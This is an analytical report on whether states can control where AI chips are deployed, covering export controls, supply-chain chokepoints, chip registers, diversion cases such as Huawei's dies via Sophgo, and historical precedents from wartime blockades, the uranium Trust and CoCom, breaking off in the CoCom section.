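# International control over where AI hardware is deployed: precedents, verification and feasibility

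## What it means to control where AI hardware is deployed

International control over AI hardware means that states try to decide where the chips that train and run advanced AI models may be located, and to enforce that decision after the chips have crossed a border. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has changed the rules several times since, including tightening them in 2023 and partly loosening them in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Other papers propose agreements under which rival states would limit their own hardware and inspect each other's. Export controls and these agreements rely on some of the same tools, but a tool that is good enough for one may be useless for the other.

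Interest in controlling hardware comes partly from the difficulty of governing data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that compute, the capacity to carry out calculations, is easier to govern because frontier AI needs a great deal of it, it occupies large and visible sites, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can count it, and very few companies make the best hardware.

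### The hardware and the world stock

An AI chip is a processor built for the huge numbers of parallel calculations that AI models need. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100, the usual standard for comparing AI chips, cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, and a current chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a microwave oven. A server is the computer that houses the chips, commonly eight in one metal case with ordinary processors, memory and network connections, and it can be sent by air freight. A data centre is the building that gives servers their power, cooling and network links. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, a hundred H100s with their cooling fit in a 12-metre container, while ten thousand draw about 10 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon built for the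 AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion.

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count is misleading, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In the last quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 325,000 H20s, which it had slowed down to satisfy American rules on sales to China, and Epoch AI converts these to fewer than 49,000 H100-equivalents. American export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. Both measures use a chip's rated speed and leave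 out memory and the links between chips, which also affect performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimates that the large chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Not all of these were running. The working total was about 16 million if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI also puts the number of physical chips at roughly 20 million, so the two totals are easy to confuse. Koopmanschap and Barten write of 20.2 million "chips", but their figure must be in H100-equivalents. They assign 1.12 million of the total, or 5.5 per cent, to China, which is close to the share of the world's computing power that *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*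 (Epoch AI, 2026) gives for Chinese companies, just over 5 per cent. As a count of physical chips, 1.12 million would also be too low, because Huawei alone shipped about 1.25 million in 2024 and 2025, according to estimates in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

The world's stock of AI chips is growing fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity chip designers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a tenth of everything the industry had sold up to the end of 2025. If the whole stock also doubles every nine months, a register that covers only new chips would include half the world's compute nine months after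 it opened and three quarters of it after eighteen months. It would still leave out the large stock of older chips, 20 million H100-equivalents.

Where AI chips are, who owns them and who uses them are separate matters. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including what China makes itself. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese owners held 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and anything that Chinese firms rent abroad. OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both rented their hardware and owned very little, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

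### Sale, location, remote access and use

A rule about AI hardware can apply at four points. Control of sale determines who may buy a chip. It applies once, when the seller asks for permission or checks the customer, and doesn't restrict what happens to the chip afterwards unless the purchase comes with conditions.

Control of location is a continuing duty to keep a chip in a certain country or building, and someone must be able to check whether it is still there. Even accurate sales records may not show this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that a chip vendor books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers and passes them on.

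Remote access means using chips located elsewhere over a network, usually by renting them. To control it, a state has to place duties on the cloud company, which knows its customers or could be required to identify them. Control of use concerns the calculations themselves, for instance whether a training run passes a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a rule applies. It requires the most knowledge of what happens inside a data centre, so operators have the most reason to resist it.

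### Whose rule it is

The same rule works differently depending on who imposes it. Under extraterritorial control, one state governs conduct or goods in another state's territory. No other state has to agree, so the rule can be adopted quickly, but the imposing state's police cannot enter a warehouse abroad without permission. A supplier coalition is a group of states that make a good or its inputs and agree to withhold it from others. It needs the consent of its members but not of its target. The coalition can withhold only what its members make, so its control weakens as the target learns to make its own.

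A mutual limit is a restriction that rival states accept for themselves and verify on each other. Verification means gathering evidence that shows, with a stated level of confidence, whether a state is following a rule. Of the three arrangements, this is the only one in which the rival might allow inspections, because it has agreed to nothing under the other two.

### Four cases

Suppose a dealer sells a server full of Nvidia chips to a Malaysian firm, and the firm moves it to Shenzhen. The sale may have been lawful, but the move is a breach known as diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a place or user that its authorisation does not cover. The server may remain subject to American law throughout, yet Malaysian customs officials are best placed to stop it, and Chinese officials have no reason to want it stopped. Trade figures suggest that such a case is plausible. China recorded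 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI calls consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This evidence is only suggestive, since two countries' records of the same trade can differ for innocent reasons. Under a mutual limit, the same move might break no rule, provided that China declared the server on arrival.

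A server can stay in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, while its owner rents it to a firm in Beijing. The server would pass every location check, and the Beijing firm could still train its model. American rules generally permit this, subject to restrictions on end use and screening against sanctions lists, according to Epoch AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board identifies such renting as a way around any verification that depends on geolocation or on tracing shipments. Unlike smuggling, renting leaves the controlling side one means of enforcement, because the owner can cut off the firm's access. Under a mutual limit, the parties would also have to decide whether the compute counts against Malaysia, where the server is, or China, where the user is, before anyone could say whether either country was over its limit.

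In the third case, a Chinese company designs an AI chip and has it made in Taiwan, using a front company to hide who the customer is. The chip is not American. Huawei relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of nearly all leading AI chips, for the logic dies that do the calculating in its Ascend chips until the controls tightened, according to You and colleagues. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from the vendor WireScreen, cites a Reuters report that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more over diverted dies. In this case, controls have to apply at the factory. A tracking feature inside the chip wouldn't help, because the company evading the controls would be designing the chip. Taiwan can police the order directly, but the United States needs either Taiwan's cooperation or a legal claim over goods made abroad.

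The last case is a data centre in Virginia that Chinese inspectors ask to enter. No hardware has been exported or smuggled, and neither export law nor a supplier coalition gives the inspectors a right of entry. They can enter only if the United States has agreed to a mutual limit that allows inspections. American officials would have reasons to hesitate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that disclosing even basic facts, such as location or computing capacity, can reveal other strategically sensitive information. Inspections would also fall most heavily on the United States, because about seven tenths of the world's AI compute is located there.

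### The argument in seven premises

The claim that states can control where AI hardware is deployed rests on premises that call for quite different kinds of evidence:

1. **Supply can be controlled.** The states that host the makers of chips, and of the machines and memory behind them, can decide who receives new ones.
2. **Law reaches the goods abroad.** A rule made in one country binds sellers, owners and landlords in others, in practice as well as on paper.
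3. **Diversion stays small.** The chips that slip away are too few to defeat the purpose of the rule.
4. **Declared chips can be checked.** An authority can confirm that the hardware reported to it exists and is where its owner claims.
5. **Undeclared chips can be found.** Somebody can discover hardware that nobody reported, including hardware that a state is trying to hide.
6. **Use can be checked.** Inspectors can learn enough about what a data centre computes to catch a forbidden use, without carrying off its secrets.
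7. **States consent and respond to violations.** Enough of the right governments agree to the scheme, pay for it, and act when someone breaks it.

Some of these premises can substitute for others. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping new chips inside monitored facilities, finding hidden capacity, and preventing forbidden work in the monitored facilities. They argue that if the first succeeds completely, the search for hidden hardware has to cover only the chips that existed when the agreement began. Premise 6 also has a fallback, because inspectors who cannot tell what a facility is computing can have it switched off, though this stops its useful work as well. Premise 7 has no such substitute. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave aside legal and sovereignty frictions, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and the response to a violation.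 Their cautious optimism about parts of the technical problem therefore does not extend to premise 2 or premise 7.

Not every aim needs every premise. Denying hardware to a rival depends mainly on premises 1 to 3, with checks on declared chips to catch diversion. It requires consent from suppliers and transit countries, but not from the rival. A mutual limit relies on premises 4 to 7. Premise 2 matters less between the parties, since each applies the rule in its own territory, but it becomes important again if a third country stays out and offers to host the chips.

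### Why denial and a mutual limit need different standards

Denial succeeds to the degree that the rival has less compute, or gets it later or at a higher price, than it otherwise would have. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. That is a serious leak, but Chinese companies owned only another 1.12 million or so openly, and the combined total is well under half of the 5 million that Epoch AI attributes to Google alone. A supporter of denial can reasonably cite that gap, although its size isn't enough to tell how much of it the controls caused.

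A mutual limit sets a fixed threshold, and the main concern is whether a party could cross it in secret. Suppose that inspectors account for 99 per cent of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and one state is hiding the other 200,000. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If the hidden chips achieve 40 per cent of that, together they perform 8 × 10^19 operations a second. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The hidden chips would reach the lowest threshold in three and a half hours and the highest in just under five months. Even 2,000 chips, a hundredth of one per cent of the stock, would reach the lowest threshold in about two weeks. How much concealment a mutual limit can tolerate therefore depends on the threshold the parties choose, and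 a strict threshold leaves very little room.

Denial and mutual limits also require different evidence. A state that practises denial can act on secret intelligence and its own suspicion, and if it wrongly refuses a licence, the result is mostly a lost sale. Under a mutual limit, each side must be able to satisfy the other with evidence it is willing to show, and a false accusation could end the agreement. The two aims also conflict somewhat over time. Epoch AI notes that Huawei now builds its chips through a separate manufacturing chain because of American restrictions on the supply of parts and equipment. Huawei accounted for only about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, but a supplier coalition cannot withhold chips made through that chain, and a later agreement could count them only with China's cooperation.

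## The chip supply chain as a point of control

The argument that states can control the supply of new chips starts with the small number of firms that can make them. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips but outsource most of the manufacturing, and several of the hardest steps have at most three suppliers at the scale AI needs.

### Where the suppliers are few

Lithography prints the pattern of a circuit onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use it. One such machine at an Intel plant weighs 165 tons, according to Epoch AI, so a government that knows ASML's deliveries should be able to account for each machine. The Dutch government can also block their export. Because China can't buy EUV machines, its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to build up fine patterns in several passes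 with older equipment, and its chips are less dense as a result. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese firms to make their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

TSMC uses ASML's machines to make an AI chip's logic dies. It then packages the dies by setting them beside their memory on a thin base layer of wiring. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, has no alternative at comparable scale or yield. A state with access to TSMC's records could count the wafers started, the working dies and the finished packages, and see who ordered them. It could also make TSMC refuse an order.

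High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Most of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The number of HBM stacks limits how many chips can be made, so counting stacks provides a check on chip numbers. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip needs eight stacks, so 80 million stacks are enough for at most ten million Blackwells. States can also withhold stacks, but buyers who expect this can stockpile them first. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms accumulated roughly 13 million stacks before the American controls on HBM took effect, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips.

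How much a restriction would affect products other than AI chips depends on the stage of the supply chain it targets. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production. A cap on CoWoS or HBM would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, while a cap on advanced logic dies would mostly affect other products.

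### From few suppliers to a register of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten base their case for control on this concentration. Every frontier chip needs an advanced die, HBM and advanced packaging, and only a handful of plants supply each. Inspectors at those plants could record every new AI chip and follow it through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. The parties would by default refuse any transfer outside the scheme and would shut down any plant they could not track. As a last resort, they could halt the production of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be technically sufficient today.

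Shutting down untracked chip plants seems plausible in Taiwan and South Korea, but no foreign government can inspect or close SMIC's plants without China's consent. The measure therefore suits a mutual limit that China accepts, and a state that only wants to deny chips to China can't count on it.

Even at a cooperative plant, dies are hard to account for because some always fail. A plant that gets 90 good dies out of every hundred could report 85 and record the other five as scrap. This is probably easier to hide where yields are poor. SMIC's reported yields for 7-nanometre chips were below 50 per cent in 2025, compared with 90 per cent for TSMC, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The separate counts of memory and packaging help because a stolen die is of little use until someone combines it with memory.

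### How Huawei got its dies from TSMC

Even with an accurate count, a manufacturer may not know who its customer really is. An American trade blacklist barred Huawei from receiving goods made with American technology, and TSMC says it stopped supplying the company in September 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, later ordered a die from TSMC that matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. The match came to light in autumn 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took a 910B apart, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department added Sophgo to the same blacklist. Sophgo had denied any business relationship with Huawei. In a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), the committee's chairman calls Sophgo Huawei's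 front company.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million matching dies. Blablová and Rahman put the figure at over two million. Huawei's later chip, the Ascend 910C, holds two dies, so two million would be enough for a million 910Cs before packaging losses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts only about 650,000 of these chips. TechInsights later also found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Much of the compute that statistics record as Chinese-made therefore came through suppliers that were supposed to withhold it.

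TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had sold to Sophgo, but it failed to identify Huawei as the real customer. Heim argues that the design should have been a warning, since it was plainly for AI and the buyer was headquartered in China. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the forbidden sales. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of dies through Sophgo, which would make the maximum fine about $1 billion. A fine of that size may deter other manufacturers, but it would not recover the dies.

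The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, responded in January 2025 with its foundry due diligence rule. Manufacturers had to presume that an advanced die needed an export licence unless they had carried out specified checks. They also had to file quarterly reports, which are about the closest thing that exists to a register at the factory. But the rule's licence requirement came from a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that this had reopened the route Huawei used. The Republican chairman of the House committee saw the same ambiguity, though he noted that many firms already behaved as if the requirement still applied.

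BIS settled the matter only on 19 November 2026. For eighteen months, the legal basis for checking customers at the most important factory in the chain had been in doubt, for reasons unrelated to engineering. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that manufacturers and packaging firms now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless an approved or authorised company designed them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that manufacturers have fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chip falls outside the controls.

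### What China makes for itself

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output. In computing speed, those chips would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch expects Nvidia to produce. At the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, the figure rises only to 6 per cent.

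Memory is the tightest constraint. About 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM, and another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can supply. The remaining 510,000 depend on HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Logic dies are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and its baseline for Ascend production requires at most 20,000 of those.

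Epoch AI estimates that, with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, claiming that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of total output for 2026, in which Nvidia's is only about 25 times Huawei's. It is closer to the narrower measure of what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone, by which Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times Huawei's.

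The memory shortage will probably ease. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while the lower speed of Huawei's Ascend chips becomes the bigger handicap. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory plants, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, in its smartphone chips from 2026 and in its Ascend chips from 2030. Most of the machines for bonding these dies fall outside export controls. Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, earned about 27 per cent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the fourth quarter.

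These numbers are fairly encouraging for a policy of denial, at least until the end of the decade, but the supplier can still undermine that policy by selling chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Even 4 per cent of Nvidia's output is a lot under a mutual limit. At 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, 880,000 H100-equivalents would complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about 33 days. Huawei's chips would do worse in practice because its software is immature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. But an agreement can hardly rely on Huawei's software staying immature, so it would need inspectors in Chinese plants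 as well as Taiwanese ones.

### When the same capability needs less compute

Better training methods can let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so a rule with a fixed compute threshold can become ineffective. Suppose a dangerous capability today takes 100,000 H100-equivalents running for three months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia somewhat below that, at 81,000. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years, and about 3,700 H100-equivalents would then be enough to reach the capability in three months. A rule that covers only clusters of 100,000 or more would by then miss nearly every cluster capable of it.

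The result is very sensitive to the assumed rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cluster after one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 50,000 | 12,500 | 3,100 |
| Threefold | 33,300 | 3,700 | 410 |
| Fivefold | 20,000 | 800 | 32 |

Nobody can fix next year's rate in a treaty, so the parties would need a way to lower the threshold without renegotiating everything.

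Better hardware makes the cluster smaller still. According to Epoch AI, chip speed has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, and computation per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years. If both trends continue, the cluster in the example shrinks from 100,000 H100s to about 900 of the newest chips, which would cost about $55 million instead of $3.4 billion. With the energy efficiency gains Epoch AI reports, the cluster would draw under 2 megawatts instead of about 100.

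Koopmanschap and Barten reply that a register at the factory doesn't depend on cluster size, because it tracks every chip. They concede that secret chip plants would become more feasible as the number of chips required falls, but expect hidden data centres to become a problem sooner. Their argument works for a perfect register, but a real one has errors, and the share of chips it can afford to miss shrinks quickly. In a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, a missing 100,000 is one in 200. If the stock keeps doubling every nine months, it reaches 320 million after three years, and a missing 3,700 is one in 86,000. A few lost shipments would supply that many chips, and so would a small part of the older stock that never went through the register.

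The same trend weakens denial less, because both sides can use the savings. A rival with one twenty-fifth of the compute still has one twenty-fifth after everyone's methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a 25-fold shortage delays the rival by just under three years, assuming its methods are equally good. That delay is a definite benefit, but whether it outweighs the drawbacks of the controls is a political judgement.

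### Spreading the work over sites and ordinary chips

A developer might also avoid a rule about large clusters by dividing a training run among several smaller ones. This is difficult because the chips need fast connections to each other. In the usual method, they process different portions of the data and repeatedly combine the model updates they compute. Inside one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second. Between racks, the rate falls to 100 gigabytes a second, according to Epoch AI, and between distant sites many chips have to share one connection.

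For a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one full set of changes at two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second. If each training step takes ten seconds, exchanging changes between sites after every step makes the run 2.6 times as long, while exchanging them after every hundred steps adds less than 2 per cent. But the copies of the model at different sites drift apart between exchanges, so the developer may need more computation to reach the same result. The strength of the objection depends on how much extra computation the biggest models would need.

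Distance from the user is a much smaller obstacle. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms could use rented chips abroad for large-scale training, because of network delays. Those delays would matter if a single training run were split between China and Malaysia, but if the whole run takes place in Malaysia, the chips exchange their results there and the user in Beijing mainly has to send data and instructions.

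A training run split across ten sites with 370 H100-equivalents each still uses 3,700 in total, and a register at the factory would include them all. The parties would have to apply the threshold to all the chips an operator controls across its sites. However, unregistered chips are harder to find at small sites.

Less specialised chips are harder to cover in the register, because its rules have to define what counts as an AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors from their analysis. Yet according to Epoch AI's comparison, Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a graphics chip without HBM, has about the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth as the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 without HBM. A state that controlled only HBM would miss both chips.

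BIS's November rule covers more chips. Manufacturers must now presume that any chip made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better is a controlled AI chip, even if it is small and has no HBM, until they have documents showing otherwise. Those processes are about ten years old and are also used to make chips for phones, televisions and cars. TSMC paused several shipments to Chinese and other customers while it checked them, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

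## Resource controls that states have enforced across borders

States have more than once controlled a valuable resource beyond their own borders, on a large scale and for years at a time. In both world wars Britain decided what much of neutral Europe could import by sea, and from 1949 to 1994 the Western powers jointly withheld a long list of technology from the Soviet bloc. There is much weaker evidence that these controls kept their targets from getting what they needed. An attempt to buy up the world's uranium, the case most like AI chips, did not stop its target from getting enough.

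### A test for enforcement at scale

A usable test has five parts: which resource the enforcer controlled, what share of world supply or trade the control covered, in whose territory it applied, how long it lasted, and what the target measurably lost. A control passes on share if it covers more than half of world supply, or more than half of a service the trade depends on heavily, such as shipping. It passes on territory if it binds people in countries that didn't make the rule, and on duration if it lasts at least three years. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

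The target's loss is the hardest part to establish because it has to be measured against what the target would have had without the control, which nobody can observe. The enforcers also kept secret their records of the blockades, the uranium purchases and CoCom, so historians started late and had few sources.

### Navicerts and the rationing of neutrals

The British fleet could stop ships bound for Hamburg easily enough. Cargoes for Rotterdam or Copenhagen were harder to control, because a neutral merchant could send them on to Germany by rail, and an officer boarding a ship in the North Sea couldn't tell which merchants would do so.

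During the First World War, Britain rationed the imports of neutral countries. Officials estimated what a country such as Denmark had imported for its own use before the war, and treated anything above that as probably meant for Germany. From 1916 they combined the rations with the navicert, a cargo certificate obtained before sailing. An exporter in New York, for example, gave details of the cargo and its buyer to British officials, who checked the buyer against their blacklists and the destination against its ration. A ship with an approved cargo could expect to pass the patrols without a long detour. This moved the check to the port of departure, where refusing a cargo caused everyone much less trouble than seizing it at sea.

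Britain revived the system in the Second World War. By 1940 it had also signed trade agreements with most of Germany's neighbours and was buying up goods in the Balkans to keep them from Germany, according to *The Total Blockade*, a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. Then Germany conquered the European coast from the North Cape to the Pyrenees. Hugh Dalton, the minister of economic warfare, told the House of Commons in July 1940 that Britain now had to control every ship crossing the Atlantic, and that inspecting them in the old way would mean diverting many to bases in Britain or West Africa. He extended navicerts to all seaborne goods for any European port, along with certain Atlantic islands and neutral ports in North Africa, according to Papers Past. *New Blockade Measures*, also in Papers Past, reports that any ship or consignment without a navicert became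 liable to seizure.

Seizures required warships, which Britain needed elsewhere. A second document, the ship's warrant, put less strain on the navy. Britain issued warrants to shipowners who accepted its rules, and only ships with a warrant could use British-controlled facilities, including coal, repairs and insurance. Under instructions dated 28 January 1941, in Qatar Digital Library's *File 28/70 Navicert Rules, Regulations and Instructions* (1941), officials in foreign ports had to have commercial facilities withheld from a suspect ship and inform the nearest naval intelligence officer. In a statement reported in Papers Past's *Navicerts System*, Dingle Foot of the Ministry of Economic Warfare said that by that month four-fifths of the shipping tonnage outside enemy countries was under British control or in the warrant scheme.

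Britain's control reached much further than the controls in the other cases here. A neutral shipowner might never meet a British cruiser, but his need for fuel and insurance gave Britain leverage over him on every voyage.

The effect on Germany is much less certain. Germany's health office attributed about 763,000 civilian deaths to the first blockade. Later historians have generally given lower figures, and many blame part of the hunger on Germany's own decisions, since the army took men, horses and nitrates from the farms. British officials did little to settle the question. According to *The Fourth Fighting Service* (2024), a study of early British economic warfare, they censored public references to the blockade into the 1930s. They printed an official history in 1937 but withheld it from the public until 1961.

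The second blockade seems to have achieved less. According to a review of W. N. Medlicott's official history (The Spectator, 1952), German submarines had always been more likely to defeat Britain than the blockade was to cripple Germany. Germany captured stocks in the countries it invaded, although it also took on their dependence on overseas imports, which now stopped. It also imported by routes that the British fleet couldn't reach, including grain and oil from the Soviet Union until June 1941 and iron ore from Sweden across the Baltic.

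Both blockades ended after Germany's defeat, though the first lasted until July 1919, eight months after the armistice. Neutral governments tolerated the system because a great power at war was prepared to seize their ships. No comparable threat backs a peacetime rule on AI chips.

### Buying up the world's uranium

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, the two possible raw materials for an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted to secure his own supply and to keep the ore from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. This effort resembles the denial of AI chips fairly closely, since the aim was to keep a rival from acquiring a particular capability by cutting off an input that few places supplied.

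Groves first had to find out where the ore was. His intelligence programme, Murray Hill, reviewed tens of thousands of documents and compiled information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). To hide the cost from Congress, officials moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, from which he funded Murray Hill and the Trust.

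The Trust extended its control abroad through contracts. The State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs* shows that Belgium gave the two governments first refusal on all uranium and thorium ore from the Congo. Belgium could keep reasonable quantities for research and for industrial uses other than energy, and it agreed to control their use. The sellers also had some bargaining power. The mining company African Metals demanded a gold clause to protect its price, but American law forbade this, so the United States paid a 15 per cent premium on its share instead.

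That detail comes from the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, which also record the Trust's other dealings. Britain had halted the mining of thorium-bearing sands in Travancore, a princely state in India, and controlled their export. The Trust was seeking complete control of Portugal's uranium and had an agreement on Brazil's sands. Groves hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years so that nothing would be left for anyone else. The committee reaffirmed that the Trust should try to get exclusive control of all deposits, wherever they were.

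By December 1945, the Trust's effort to control uranium and thorium seemed to have nearly succeeded. Groves (1945) wrote to the committee's chairman that the Trust countries produced 97 per cent of the world's uranium and about 65 per cent of its thorium, but that complete control was impossible.

The 97 per cent figure covered only countries that were already producing. For low-grade deposits that might open in ten years or more, regardless of cost, Groves estimated that the Trust countries held 35 per cent and that Russia and Argentina held the rest. He told the committee that there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union, and he thought it improbable that the country could use its ore unless it disregarded production costs completely.

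The Soviet Union did largely disregard the costs, and it also sought uranium abroad. On 23 November 1945, ten days before Groves signed his letter, Czechoslovakia secretly agreed to sell the Soviet Union all the uranium from the mines at Jáchymov. In *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, Zeman suggests that the Soviet side may have modelled the treaty on the Western agreement with Belgium, which its spies had reported. In 1948 the mines employed 7,966 people, including 3,563 German prisoners of war, and from 1949 the government also sent Czechoslovak prisoners there. The richest uranium deposits in Europe were just across the border, in the Soviet zone of Germany, though nobody knew of them in August 1945.

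Until those mines were producing, the Soviet project relied largely on captured uranium. In May 1945 its main laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) describes how Soviet physicists then searched occupied Germany for more. They found nearly 100 tons at a bombed factory in Oranienburg and over 100 tons at a leather tannery in a town called Neustadt. In all, the search teams sent home about 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. The uranium in this material probably weighed more than twice the 100 tons that Groves took as the smallest practical working stock for an atomic project. Germany had acquired some of its uranium from the Belgian Congo, so the Trust did not control some of the earlier output of the mine it was guarding.

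The Soviet Union's first research reactor needed 46 tons of uranium, and its first plutonium production reactor needed 150. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, believed that the German uranium saved about a year, according to a colleague cited by Oleynikov. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American intelligence had estimated in 1946 that the test would come between 1950 and 1953 (Steury, *CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). If Kurchatov was right, the test would have come in 1950 without the German uranium, at the early end of the estimated range.

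That suggests a shortage of ore slowed the Soviet project for a time. The Trust's part in the delay is less clear, because the Soviet Union also lacked developed mines, and opening them would have taken time in any case. The Trust did much better at supplying the American programme. In 1947 the United States obtained 1,440 tons of uranium concentrate from the Congo, 137 from Canada and none from its own mines, according to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre of the Cold War*. The Congo still provided three quarters of the supply in 1951.

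The Trust's monopoly failed to keep uranium from other states because uranium turned out to be much more common than the Allies had thought, and because a small fraction of the world's supply was enough for a first bomb. Nobody broke the monopoly by smuggling ore out of the Trust's mines.

### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, lasted longer than any of the other controls and covered far more goods. It was not based on a treaty, and Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, calls it a gentlemen's understanding among the NATO countries except Iceland, together with Japan and Australia. The members agreed on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and each enforced the lists by requiring its firms to get a licence to export listed items. For the more sensitive items, the firm's government also needed the consent of every other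 member. The United States used this veto most often.

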